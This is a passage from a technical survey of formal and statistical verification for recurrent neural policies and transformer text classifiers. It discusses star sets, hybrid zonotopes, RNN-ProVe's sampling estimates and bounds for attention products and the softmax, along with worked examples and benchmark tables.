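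The exact method also yields counterexamples. It adds inequalities on the coefficients that describe the inputs but never adds new coefficients, so any star that reaches a wrong label also identifies the input sequences that lead there. At 20 steps, it found such sequences for 12 of the 25 inputs. RnnVerify, however, had reported the network robust for all 25 at every horizon, and it still did so when Tran and colleagues raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1.

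Jacoby and colleagues compared the winner only with the runner-up, which could explain some of the disagreement, but it is hard to see how that would account for a proof that covers changes a hundred times as large. Running the network on one of the reported sequences would show whether that violation is real. Until someone resolves the conflict, RnnVerify's proofs are an uncertain standard of comparison.

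The next table compares the approximate star method with RnnVerify at 20 steps on the six larger networks. Each entry gives how many of the 25 inputs were proved robust and the average time.

| Units with memory | RnnVerify | Stars, ranges from linear programs | Stars, quick ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25, 5.0 s | 23, 0.08 s | 23, 0.05 s |
| 2 + 2 (two layers) | 25, 8.3 s | 9, 91.7 s | 6, 0.28 s |
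| 4 | 12, 150.8 s | 25, 0.13 s | 24, 0.05 s |
| 4 + 2 | 15, 14.1 s | 18, 14.3 s | 15, 0.33 s |
| 4 + 4 | 8, 2.6 s | 21, 509.0 s | 12, 0.43 s |
| 8 | 2, 14.4 s | 17, 10.6 s | 9, 0.07 s |

Stars produced more proofs than RnnVerify on the four networks with at least four units in the first layer. Over all horizons from 2 to 20 steps, the full results for these networks total 1,666 proofs out of 1,900 for stars and 968 for RnnVerify. The paper's text gives 1,672 and 1,241, a smaller improvement, but the figure of 968 fits the totals that Jacoby and colleagues published.

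Networks with two recurrent layers were much harder to verify with stars than networks with one. On the 2 + 2 network, the number of proofs fell from 23 at five steps to 9 at 20. On the 4 + 4 network, most proofs still succeeded, but the average time rose from 0.07 to 509 seconds. Every step adds new input coefficients and up to three inequalities per relaxed ReLU, so the linear programs keep growing. Using quick ranges avoids these programs and kept every average time below half a second, but it produced fewer proofs.

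These results cover only ReLU networks. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) extends stars to LSTMs, but its rule for multiplying two stars is unsound. The rule multiplies the centres and keeps the original basis vectors, leaving out the terms in which a centre or basis vector of one star multiplies a basis vector of the other. For example, if two numbers each lie between 1 and 3, each has centre 2 and basis vector 1, and their product can be anything from 1 to 9. If the rule adds the two deviations to the product of the centres, it gives a range of only 2 to 6. The paper's robustness percentages are therefore not proven.

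### Following a policy and its environment together

PROVER and the star method analyze an isolated network around given input sequences. In a closed loop, the policy's action helps determine its next observation, so the inputs cannot vary independently of the hidden state. Adding an independent input set at each step would still be sound, but it would combine hidden states from one run with observations from another, and the errors would build up. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that early closed-loop tools often had large over-approximation errors.

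Zhang and Xu compute exact reachable sets for closed loops in which ReLU recurrent networks represent both the controller and the environment. They use hybrid zonotopes, which are sets of the form

G_c ξ_c + G_b ξ_b + c, where A_c ξ_c + A_b ξ_b = b

Each entry of ξ_c ranges from −1 to 1, and each entry of ξ_b is either −1 or 1. Each choice of ξ_b gives one convex piece, so a set with k binary entries can have up to 2^k pieces, which a star method would have to list separately.

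When a ReLU's input range straddles zero, its graph consists of two line segments, and a binary entry selects between them. Each such ReLU adds one binary entry, four continuous entries and three equations, so the description grows linearly with the number of these ReLUs, not exponentially. Checking whether the set touches a forbidden region can still take exponential time, because it requires solving a MILP.

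### Pairs of states and backward sets

Zhang and Xu store all pairs (x_1, x_t) of a starting state and the state it leads to at step t, rather than only the states at step t. The hidden states all start at zero and there is no outside disturbance, so x_1 determines the whole run. To keep the pairs exact, each layer combines a stored hidden state with a new input only if both come from the same x_1. Sharing the variables ξ between the sets enforces this condition, so the method needs no unrolled copy of the network.

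The same set of pairs can be used in both directions:

- For the forward reachable set, keep the pairs whose first state lies in the initial set, and collect their second states. The result contains every state the system can be in at step t.
- For the backward reachable set, keep the pairs whose second state lies in the unsafe region, and collect their first states. The result contains every starting state that leads there at step t.

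Suppose the state is a single number in [0, 4] and each step replaces x by ReLU(x − 1). Two steps later the state is max(0, x_1 − 2), so the pairs are (x_1, max(0, x_1 − 2)). Starting states in [0, 3] lead to the forward set [0, 1]. If states of 1.5 or more are unsafe, the backward set is [3.5, 4].

The system is safe up to the horizon if the forward sets never meet the unsafe region, or equivalently if the backward sets never meet the initial set. The forward calculation usually takes less computation because it can start from the initial set alone, while the backward calculation typically has to cover the whole range of possible states. A smaller starting set leaves fewer ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. The backward set is more useful when the proof fails, since running the system from any initial state in the exact backward set produces a complete sequence of states that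 reaches the unsafe region.

To limit computation, the user can set a maximum number of binary entries. The tool ranks the open ReLUs of all layers and steps by the area of the triangle that would replace each one, then encodes those with the largest triangles exactly and relaxes the rest. For an input range [l, u], the area is −lu/2, which is 1 for [−1, 2] and 0.1 for [−0.1, 2]. Relaxation can make the computed sets too large, but they remain sound. A backward set that is too large can include safe starting states, so a simulation has to confirm each suspected violation.

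### Two carts

The main test system is two carts with springs and dampers acting on them. Its state has four numbers, the positions and velocities of the carts, and the controller applies a force to each cart. Zhang and Xu trained one recurrent network with 4 units to imitate the carts and another with 8 units to imitate an existing controller.

Zhang and Xu computed forward sets up to T = 5. Because x_1 is the starting state, this covers four transitions of 0.1 seconds each, or 0.4 seconds. The number of open ReLUs was 3, 5, 6 and 9 at steps 2 to 5, so nine binary entries were enough for exact sets. With only two, the sets were visibly larger. They give no running times and name better computational efficiency as a goal for future work. The example therefore does not show how the method would compare with unrolling or a direct MILP on a policy as large as the lunar lander's.

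For the backward calculation, they chose a small unsafe region and found the initial states that reach it at step 5. They then describe the unsafe sequences by combining this set with the forward sets that start from it. Taken literally, this combination also includes sequences that switch from one run to another between steps. Their earlier definition excludes these sequences because it requires every state to follow from the one before.

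The proof covers the network that imitates the carts, but Zhang and Xu do not bound the difference between that network and the carts' actual motion. They could have avoided this problem here, because the carts' equations are linear and a hybrid zonotope can represent them exactly.

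## Estimating how often a recurrent policy misbehaves

Overestimating the set of reachable hidden states can make a safe policy look unsafe. Suppose the corridor robot from the section on finite controllers stores the lamp signal in two hidden units, as (1, 0) after a flash on the left and (0, 1) after a flash on the right. Interval bounds enclose both points in a square that also contains (0, 0). If the policy would turn into the pit from (0, 0), a verifier using these bounds reports a violation, although no run produces that hidden state.

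RNN-ProVe, which Marzari and Marchesini published in May 2026, estimates what share of a recurrent policy's hidden states lead to a bad action, and it tries to count only the states that can actually occur. The result is a percentage with an error margin, not a proof or a counterexample.

### Feasible and violating hidden states

The definitions apply to one situation at a time. A situation is an environment state s and the observation o that the agent receives there.

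- H is the box of all values that the hidden state could take.
- H* is the set of feasible hidden states, those that the policy can have when it arrives in s after some feasible history.
- Γ is the set of feasible hidden states from which the policy then acts badly. If f(h, o) is a margin that is positive when the policy chooses an acceptable action, Γ contains every h in H* with f(h, o) ≤ 0.

The goal is to estimate the volume of Γ. In a navigation task, for example, s might be a cell next to an obstacle, and the bad action a move into it. For a team of agents, Marzari and Marchesini treat each agent separately and report the largest volume.

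### Why the exact volume is hard to compute

Computing this volume exactly is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where a computer can check each proposed solution quickly. Counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula is one of the hardest of these problems, and is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula has any solution.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, had already proved that counting the violating inputs of a feed-forward network is this hard. They reused the encoding of 3-SAT from *Reluplex* and observed that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input. Marzari and Marchesini extend the result to recurrent policies by considering a single step with the observation fixed. The hidden state is then the only input, so the policy is a feed-forward network that can encode any 3-SAT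 formula.

Their proof sketch equates counting solutions with measuring a volume, but each solution is a single point, which has no volume. An extra layer can fix this by rounding each hidden unit to 0 or 1, except in a very thin band around 1/2. Each assignment of the n variables then fills 1/2ⁿ of the box, apart from the bands. For example, the formula "x_1 or x_2 or x_3" has seven solutions among eight assignments, so its violating volume is almost exactly 7/8. Anyone who could compute such volumes exactly could multiply by 2ⁿ and round to get the number of solutions.

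Sampling avoids this difficulty because it only estimates the volume, which is easier than computing it exactly. With 30 variables, one extra solution changes the volume by less than a billionth, which is too small a change to detect with an estimate that has an error of 0.01.

### Learning which states are feasible

RNN-ProVe works as follows:

1. While the policy trains in a simulator, the tool records pairs of environment states and hidden states. The training method encourages varied actions, so that the recordings cover many different histories.
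2. It trains a classifier, a small neural network that predicts whether a hidden state h is feasible in an environment state s.
3. For the situation of interest, it draws random hidden states from the box H and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
4. It gives the policy the observation o with each accepted hidden state and counts the bad actions.

The error margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If p is the true rate of bad actions and p̂ is the rate among N independent samples, then

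Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of 0.01 with 99% confidence, this is ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500 samples. Halving the error requires four times as many samples. N counts only the accepted states, so if the classifier accepts one draw in eight, the tool needs about 212,000 draws.

Marzari and Marchesini apply the inequality twice, once to the N policy checks and once to the M held-out examples used to measure the classifier's error rate. The total margin is the measured error rate plus the two sampling errors. In their worked example, the classifier is wrong on 1% of the held-out examples, and the target is a total margin of 5% with 99.9% confidence. This allows a sampling error of 2% and δ = 0.0005 for each part, which requires ln(4000)/0.0008, or about 10,370 samples per part. The paper prints ln(2000) in the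 formula, which would give 9,501, but its stated result of 10,362 is close to the correct value.

### Grid navigation and box pushing

The single-agent tests use grids with obstacles on about a fifth of the cells. The agent sees only the neighbouring cells and must not move into an obstacle. In Box Pushing, two agents must push a large box at the same time, and each should choose the push action when it stands in front of the box. Marzari and Marchesini trained ten policies for each task, all using a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM that stores only one vector.

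The RNN-ProVe paper compares its method with two alternatives on the navigation tasks. One calculates the exact volume using the linear bounds of POPQORN, the earlier verifier from the last section, together with the same learned classifier. The other draws a million hidden states from the box and skips the classifier. RNN-ProVe also draws a million states. The table gives the average violation rates.

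| Task | Hidden units | Linear bounds | No classifier | RNN-ProVe (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43%, 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.00 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01%, 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | timeout (45 min) | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 |
| Box Pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 per agent | – | – | 1.18% ± 1.76 |
| Box Pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 per agent | – | – | 1.73% ± 2.12 |

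RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds in every row. That time cannot include training the classifier, which ran for 1,000 epochs.

On the 4 × 4 grid, the classifier accepted about 13% of the draws, and the averages imply that it would have rejected the hidden states behind roughly 99% of the violations in the unfiltered sample. The 8 × 8 result would interest a designer most, because these policies had performed well in training. A map of the violations shows which cells are responsible.

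Marzari and Marchesini describe the rate on the 16 × 16 grid as below 1%, but given the margin, it could be as high as 3.4%. The rates for Box Pushing could also be as high as 2.9% and 3.9%.

The multi-agent figures also understate how often the team fails. The box doesn't move if either agent fails to push, so the team's failure rate lies between the larger of the two individual rates and their sum. If each agent fails in 1.7% of cases, independently of the other, the team fails in about 3.4%. Marzari and colleagues say in their survey that it is an open question when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee the safety of a team.

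### How much depends on the classifier

The published margins are sound only if the classifier is as accurate as the calculation assumes. They match the formula if M equals N in every row, so drawing ten times as many hidden states also shrank the classifier's part of the margin. That is justified only if the held-out set also grew tenfold.

The theorem also multiplies the violation rate among accepted states by the volume of the whole box, although that rate applies only to the accepted part. On the 4 × 4 grid, the classifier accepts 13% of the box, so a violation rate of 1.42% among accepted states corresponds to 0.18% of the box. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as shares of the accepted states.

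With that reading, however, classifier mistakes can add more error than the margin allows for. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier was wrong on 1.64% of the held-out examples, and the margin includes 1.64 percentage points for this. If the classifier were also wrong on 1.64% of the box, the infeasible states it accepted could make up 13% of all accepted states. Its error rate could also be higher on random draws than on held-out examples, because most random draws look unlike anything in the recordings.

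The feasible set has zero volume in these tasks. Observations and actions take finitely many values, so there are finitely many histories of each length, and each history produces a single hidden state. A random draw from the box would almost never match one of these states exactly. The classifier accepts draws that resemble feasible states, so it also determines how much volume each feasible state receives. On the 4 × 4 grid, an exact test of feasibility and the learned classifier gave nearly the same violation rate (1.44% and 1.43%). This is the best evidence for the approach, but it comes from the smallest task.

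The recordings have two further weaknesses:

- They come from training, while the network's weights are still changing. The final network may assign a different hidden state to the same history, so old recordings are reliable only if someone replays the histories through the final network.
- They come from a simulator. A real sensor that sometimes misreads a wall can produce histories, and therefore hidden states, that never occurred in training. The classifier may reject these states as infeasible, and the estimate then leaves out the very cases that matter in use.

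### From a share of volume to a failure rate

Even with a perfect classifier, the share would not be a probability of failure, because it weights feasible hidden states by volume, while a policy in use reaches some of them constantly and others almost never. Suppose 98% of runs reach a cell by the direct route, and the resulting hidden states fill 5% of the feasible volume. If the policy fails only after the direct route, RNN-ProVe reports 5%, although the policy fails on 98% of its visits to the cell. If it fails only after the other routes, RNN-ProVe reports 95%, although the policy fails on 2% of its visits.

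Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, weight each input by its operational profile, the probability that it occurs in use. For a recurrent policy in state s, the corresponding failure rate is

Σ_h P(h | s) · [f(h, o) ≤ 0]

where P(h | s) is the probability of hidden state h on arrival in s, and the bracket is 1 if the policy acts badly and 0 otherwise.

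With a simulator, one can estimate this rate without a classifier by running the finished policy many times and counting its failures. The same 26,500 samples then bound the failure rate to within 0.01, if the simulator produces each history as often as it occurs in reality. Counting whole runs that end in a collision gives the failure rate per run, which RNN-ProVe does not estimate because it checks one action at a time. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds such tests into training. Training starts with a small region of operating conditions and enlarges it as long as statistical tests in simulation confirm that the controller is safe there.

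RNN-ProVe's equal weighting of histories makes more sense if nobody knows how often each one will occur. Marzari and Marchesini interpret their percentages as a measure of how a policy behaves on arbitrary feasible histories, including unusual ones. The percentages are useful for comparing policies or finding weaknesses, but they don't predict an accident rate.

Rare failures are difficult for any sampling method. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very low rates require very large samples. They attribute this to the counting problem itself, but much of the sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives no tighter a bound when the rate is low. To show with 99% confidence that a rate is below one in a million, it requires an error of 0.000001 and therefore 2.6 trillion samples. If none of the samples fails, the bound (1 − ε)^N from the section on finite controllers requires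 only 4.6 million.

### Small policies with worst-case proofs

Marzari and Marchesini argue that current methods cannot effectively verify recurrent policies. Their experiments support this for one adapted tool, but other researchers had already verified recurrent policies in closed loops. Marzari and Marchesini cite the unrolling method of Akintunde and colleagues but not its successors by Hosseini and Lomuscio and by Hosseini and colleagues. The verified lunar lander policy has 64 recurrent units, twice as many as any single policy in the RNN-ProVe tests, and the proofs cover ten steps.

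These proofs don't need a classifier to exclude infeasible hidden states, because every hidden state in a MILP solution belongs to a possible run of the modelled system. Hosseini and colleagues' method also handles teams of agents. Marzari and Marchesini could even have used a single-agent tool on Box Pushing, because they checked each agent separately.

Their claim is more convincing in cases these methods handle poorly, such as GRU gates, long horizons or environments without known equations. RNN-ProVe needs only recorded runs, but its current version is limited to discrete states, observations and actions.

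### Reasons for each kind of guarantee

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) points out that designers often claim a network behaves correctly with high probability rather than always. A yes-or-no verifier cannot rank two networks that both have at least one violating input, but a violation rate can. Bensalem and colleagues consider a perfect network unlikely for any real-world task, because failures are so easy to find. If they are right, a worst-case check of a network built for such a task will usually end in a counterexample, which leaves open how often the network fails. *PRBench* (2025) adds that many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable threshold.

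Supporters of worst-case guarantees worry that sampling may miss the rare inputs that cause the most severe violations. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), a study of networks that help run power grids, gives the same warning. An average also offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the history. If 1% of feasible histories lead to a collision, the attacker needs to find only one of them.

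*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes further problems with both probabilistic and worst-case guarantees. Probabilistic guarantees depend on assumptions about the inputs that may fail in practice, and they are hard to combine with proofs about conventional software. Worst-case guarantees scale poorly and need assumptions about the environment. Overestimating the worst case can also make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

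For policies, the choice of method often depends on how much is known about the environment. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that tests on complete runs can bound the rate of violations while treating the policy as a black box, but may not account for the worst run. Worst-case certificates do account for it, but they require known dynamics or extra mathematical conditions. Where reliable equations exist and the policy is small, a closed-loop proof gives the stronger result for the time horizon it covers. Where only a simulator exists, counting failures over complete runs estimates the accident rate more directly than measuring a share of hidden-state volume.

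## Robustness of transformer text classifiers

A text classifier reads a sentence and returns a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It does not act on an environment, so work on verifying transformer classifiers has concentrated on local robustness. The transformer first replaces each word with its embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that it learns during training. The usual property lets the embedding of one chosen word vary while the rest of the sentence stays fixed:

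for all x′ with ‖x′ − x_r‖ ≤ ε: the label stays the same

Here x_r is the original embedding of the word at position r, and the permitted vectors x′ form a ball of radius ε around it. The largest ε for which a tool finds a proof is the word's certified radius. If two sound tools analyse the same network, the one that certifies a larger radius has tighter bounds.

### Products of two uncertain numbers

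When one word's embedding varies, so do its query, key and value. In the first attention layer, the vectors of all the other words are fixed, so every query-key multiplication has at least one fixed factor and is linear, except the product of the varied word's query and its own key. The first layer's output at every position depends on the varied word, so all queries, keys and values in the second layer are uncertain.

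For a 32-word sentence with 256 query entries per word, computing one layer's attention scores takes 32 × 32 × 256 = 262,144 multiplications. Only 256 of these have two uncertain factors in the first layer, but all of them do in later layers.

A verifier must bound each of these products between two planes. Suppose q lies in [0, 2] and k lies in [1, 3]. Since q ≥ 0 and k ≤ 3, the product q(3 − k) is nonnegative, so qk ≤ 3q. Likewise, (2 − q)(k − 1) is nonnegative, so qk ≤ q + 2k − 2. The table compares these two upper planes and their average, 2q + k − 1, with the true product.

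| (q, k) | True value of qk | 3q | q + 2k − 2 | 2q + k − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 2), the centre | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each plane is exact at one of the corners (2, 1) and (0, 3) and off by 4 at the other. Taking the smaller of the two values at every point would give a tighter bound than either plane, but that bound has a crease, so it isn't linear. A tool that kept both planes for every product would soon have exponentially many combinations to track. A weighted average of the two planes is also a valid bound, as with PROVER's planes for LSTM gates.

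In this example, each of these averages overestimates the true product by a mean of 1. In general, this mean error is the width of q's range times the width of k's range, divided by 4, so doubling both widths quadruples it.

### The first verifier for transformers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the first robustness verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. The verifier uses one formula for the upper plane of every product and another for the lower plane. In the example, these planes are 3q and q. Shi and colleagues call them optimal. These planes minimise the average error, but so does every mixture of them with the alternative planes.

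To bound the softmax, the verifier first bounds each exponential above by a chord and below by a tangent. It then sums these bounds, bounds the reciprocal of the sum in the same way, and treats the division as another product.

Substituting linear bounds backwards through attention is slow because each position depends on every other, so it requires separate coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues instead carry bounds forwards through the attention layers, expressing them directly in terms of the words being varied, and substitute backwards only through the other layers. On a small classifier of Yelp reviews, this cut the time from 140 to 26 seconds, while the average certified radius barely changed, from 0.947 to 0.946. Carrying bounds forwards through every layer took 12 seconds but gave an average certified radius of only 0.599.

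The main tests used classifiers with one to three layers, trained on Yelp reviews or on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The table gives average radii in Euclidean distance. Each average covers ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words in the one-word tests and at most 16 in the two-word tests.

| Classifier | Interval bounds, one word | Linear bounds, one word | Nearest label-changing word | Linear bounds, two words |
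|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 layer | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 0.229 |
| SST, 2 layers | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.149 |
| SST, 3 layers | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 0.083 |
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.290 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.078 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.035 |

Interval bounds are useless for transformer text classifiers because each extra layer shrinks the radius they certify by a factor of at least 300. Linear bounds certify far larger radii, but these also shrink with depth, especially on the Yelp classifiers.

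Shi and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement to find the nearest one that changes the label. A classifier's true robust radius cannot exceed the distance to that word, but it can be smaller, because a closer vector that belongs to no word may also change the label. The gap between this distance and the certified radius therefore reflects both loose bounds and any real weakness of the classifier to such vectors.

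These proofs cover slightly simplified transformers. Layer normalisation usually subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, but Shi and colleagues left out the division because this made the bounds tighter. They report comparable accuracy without it. They did not attempt large pre-trained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify with tight bounds at the time.

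### Choosing a mixture for each product

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) replace the fixed planes with adjustable mixtures in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Their tool, BuFFeT, uses the fact that the smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b). If a and b are the two upper planes, replacing this ReLU by its linear lower bound α(a − b) gives

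(1 − α)a + αb

The slope α thus becomes the weight of the mixture. Setting α = 0 gives the plane that Shi and colleagues use. The construction for lower planes is similar.

The best mixture depends on how q and k vary together. Suppose both depend on a single number t between −1 and 1, with q = 1 + t and k = 2 − t. Their product is then at most 2.25. The plane 3q becomes 3 + 3t, which can reach 6, and the plane q + 2k − 2 becomes 3 − t, which can reach 4. With α = 3/4, the terms in t cancel and the upper bound is 3 for every t.

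BuFFeT has two ways to choose α. The rule-based version computes the range [l, u] of a − b, then sets α = 0 if |l| > |u| and α = 1 if |u| > |l|, which selects the single plane that gives the ReLU relaxation the smaller area. But the published formulas always give |l| = |u|. In the example, a − b = 2q − 2k + 2, which ranges from −4 to 4. In general, u is the product of the widths of the ranges of q and k, and l is its negative. The rule can select one plane over the other only if the tool also accounts for how q and k depend on the input. The implementation presumably does this, since its results differ from those of the fixed planes.

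The other version adjusts every α by gradient descent, much as PROVER does with its weights. It starts from random values and stops as soon as the lower bound on the margin is positive.

Liu and colleagues tested ten encoder models, five for each of two review datasets. For each dataset, four models had one, two, three and six layers respectively, and the fifth was TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. They ran 140 tasks per model, 1,400 in total, and varied one word in each task. They used the method of Shi and colleagues as the baseline.

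With one layer, the new method made little difference, as expected, because so few products have two uncertain factors. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times the baseline's with the rule and up to 3.6 times with gradient descent. For TinyBERT, the improvement was up to about 2.7 times. The rule did worse than the baseline on a few tasks with deeper models, and gradient descent did worse on one.

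Gradient descent was more precise but took 34 to 97 times as long. The table gives the average time in seconds to find one certified radius on two graphics processors.

| Model | SST: baseline | SST: rule | SST: gradient descent | Yelp: baseline | Yelp: rule | Yelp: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.7 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.7 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 13.0 |
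| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.7 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 77.6 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 973.5 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 673.4 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 175.4 |

Some of this time is avoidable. In one run that Liu and colleagues plot, gradient descent needed about 600 steps to match the baseline because it started from random mixtures. Starting from α = 0 and keeping the best bound found so far would ensure the result is never worse than the baseline. They list a similar change as future work.

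The largest improvements are also not typical. In a smaller test on the three-layer SST model, Liu and colleagues fixed the radius and compared lower bounds on the margin. Gradient descent improved the bound by only 0.46% on average.

The improvements start from small radii. BuFFeT's tests measure distance as the sum of the changes to all entries. By this measure, Shi and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.284 for their three-layer Yelp model, while the nearest label-changing word was 15.0 away. A radius 3.6 times as large would cover only 7% of that distance. The baseline is also six years old, and Liu and colleagues do not compare BuFFeT with α,β-CROWN, which also supports transformers.

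### Tighter bounds on the softmax

BuFFeT's mixtures do not address the errors from the exponentials and reciprocals in the softmax. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces those errors by using curves instead of straight lines as bounds. The lower bounds are convex (curving upwards) and the upper bounds are concave (curving downwards), so the region between them is convex and standard solvers can optimise over it efficiently.

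With two scores, the attention weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the second score minus the first. If d can take any value from −2 to 2, the weight ranges from 0.119 to 0.881 and equals 0.5 at d = 0. For this range, Wei and colleagues' formulas give the following bounds on the weight at d = 0.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds on the exponential and the reciprocal | 0.206 | 0.912 |
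| Curved bounds on the exponential and the reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curved bounds that go through the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The linear upper bound of 0.912 is higher than 0.881, the largest weight possible anywhere in the range. It is loose because the method relaxes the exponential and the reciprocal one after the other, and the errors add up. The last method takes the logarithm of the softmax, bounds that, and exponentiates the result. Wei and colleagues prove that its upper bound is never looser than those of the other two methods, for any number of scores. They prove the same for its lower bound with two scores. With more scores there are exceptions, but they seem rare in their numerical tests.

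Separate bounds on each weight also ignore that the weights add up to 1. If two words both have the value 5, attention returns 5 whatever the weights are. A tool that lets each weight vary independently between 0.119 and 0.881 would bound the result only between 1.2 and 8.8. Wei and colleagues point out that Shi and colleagues did not require the weights to add up to 1, while a later verifier by Bonaert and others did.

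Combining better softmax bounds with better product planes can improve the margin more than either does alone. In the fixed-radius test by Liu and colleagues, the logarithmic softmax bounds improved the margin by 1.18% on average, more than BuFFeT's mixtures did, and the two together improved it by 1.61%.

### Branch and bound for attention

If no choice of planes is tight enough, a verifier can split the ranges. Splitting q's range of [0, 2] at 1 gives two cases and reduces the average error of the upper plane from 1 to 0.5. Splitting k's range at 2 as well gives four cases with an average error of 0.25. Unlike a ReLU, a product stays curved however narrow the ranges are. It also has no natural splitting point, so the verifier has to choose where to split as well as which quantity to split.

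*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* develops branch and bound for nonlinear operations such as multiplication, and α,β-CROWN includes the method. No tool can split all of the hundreds of thousands of products in a layer, so branch and bound helps most when a few splits are enough to close a small remaining gap.

The α,β-CROWN team used this work to design a transformer benchmark for the annual verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues describe it in their report on the 2026 contest. It consists of two small vision transformers, which treat patches of an image much as a text transformer treats words. One has two layers and the other three, and each has about 70,000 parameters. Both use batch normalisation, which is linear after training, instead of the usual layer normalisation. They classify small colour pictures with accuracies of 60%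 and 62%. In each of the 200 cases, a tool has 100 seconds to prove that the label stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255.

The benchmark excludes all images for which an attack succeeded or a basic linear method already found a proof, so the share of cases a tool solves does not indicate how robust the models are. This selection also makes unsound tools hard to catch, as acknowledged in the benchmark's description, because hardly any remaining cases have a known counterexample that could expose a false proof.

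Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest list the benchmark among their entries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled at least 84 of the 200 cases, a figure inferred from its totals over all the benchmarks. It scored 2,344.0 points overall, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Kaulen and colleagues reprint descriptions from that year in which the developers of α,β-CROWN and PyRAT say their tools support transformers.

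Another 2026 benchmark checks whether an image generator places a vehicle at the requested distance. Some of its eight networks contain vision transformers, and the largest has 68 million parameters. Both leading tools solved 20 of the 21 cases. Only five inputs vary, compared with 3,072 colour values in the other benchmark, so a tool can split the inputs directly instead of the products inside the network. The number of uncertain inputs may therefore matter more than model size.

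Ladner and colleagues describe no benchmark that requires a proof about a transformer that reads text. They do cite a newer attempt to verify language models, *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*, a September 2026 paper by the developers of NeuralSAT.

### What a ball around a word covers

Most vectors in a ball around a word's embedding don't correspond to any word. A proof covers a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies inside the ball, which one can check by measuring the distance. The average certified radius for the three-layer SST classifier is 0.173. With that radius, a proof for "great" would cover "excellent" if it were 0.15 away but not "superb" if it were 0.40 away, even though both are good substitutes. The proof would also cover "terrible" if it were 0.15 away, guaranteeing that the classifier gives the sentence the same label after a change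 that reverses its meaning.

Liu and colleagues write that certified robustness can ease concern about synonym attacks within the certified radius, but they concede that a ball of that radius may contain few meaningful words.

Certified radii tend to be smallest for the words whose substitution matters most. Shi and colleagues divided each word's radius by the length of its embedding and took a small result as a sign that the word is important. In 100 SST sentences, the words ranked most important had an average sentiment strength of 0.57, on a scale from 0 for neutral to 2 for very positive or very negative, compared with 0.01 for those ranked least important. On Yelp, the method identified words such as "terrible" and "best" as important, and mostly full stops as unimportant.

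If only one word can change, running the classifier on every possible replacement makes a proof about a ball unnecessary. Shi and colleagues did this to find the nearest label-changing word. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, it takes 30,000 runs and gives an exact result for real words. Changing two words takes 900 million runs. If each of 20 words has ten synonyms, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ possible sentences, and only a proof could cover them all. Proofs are therefore most useful when many words can change at once, but all 1,400 of BuFFeT's tasks vary a single word. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, allowing a second word to vary roughly halved the certified radius, even though the sentences were shorter.

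Other edits lie outside the ball, whatever its radius:

- Insertions and deletions change the number of words, while every input in the ball has the same number. Inserting "not" into "the film was good" also moves "good" to a new position, and transformers usually encode position in their input.
- Rewordings such as "I enjoyed the film" change several words and their order. The proof holds all but the chosen words fixed.
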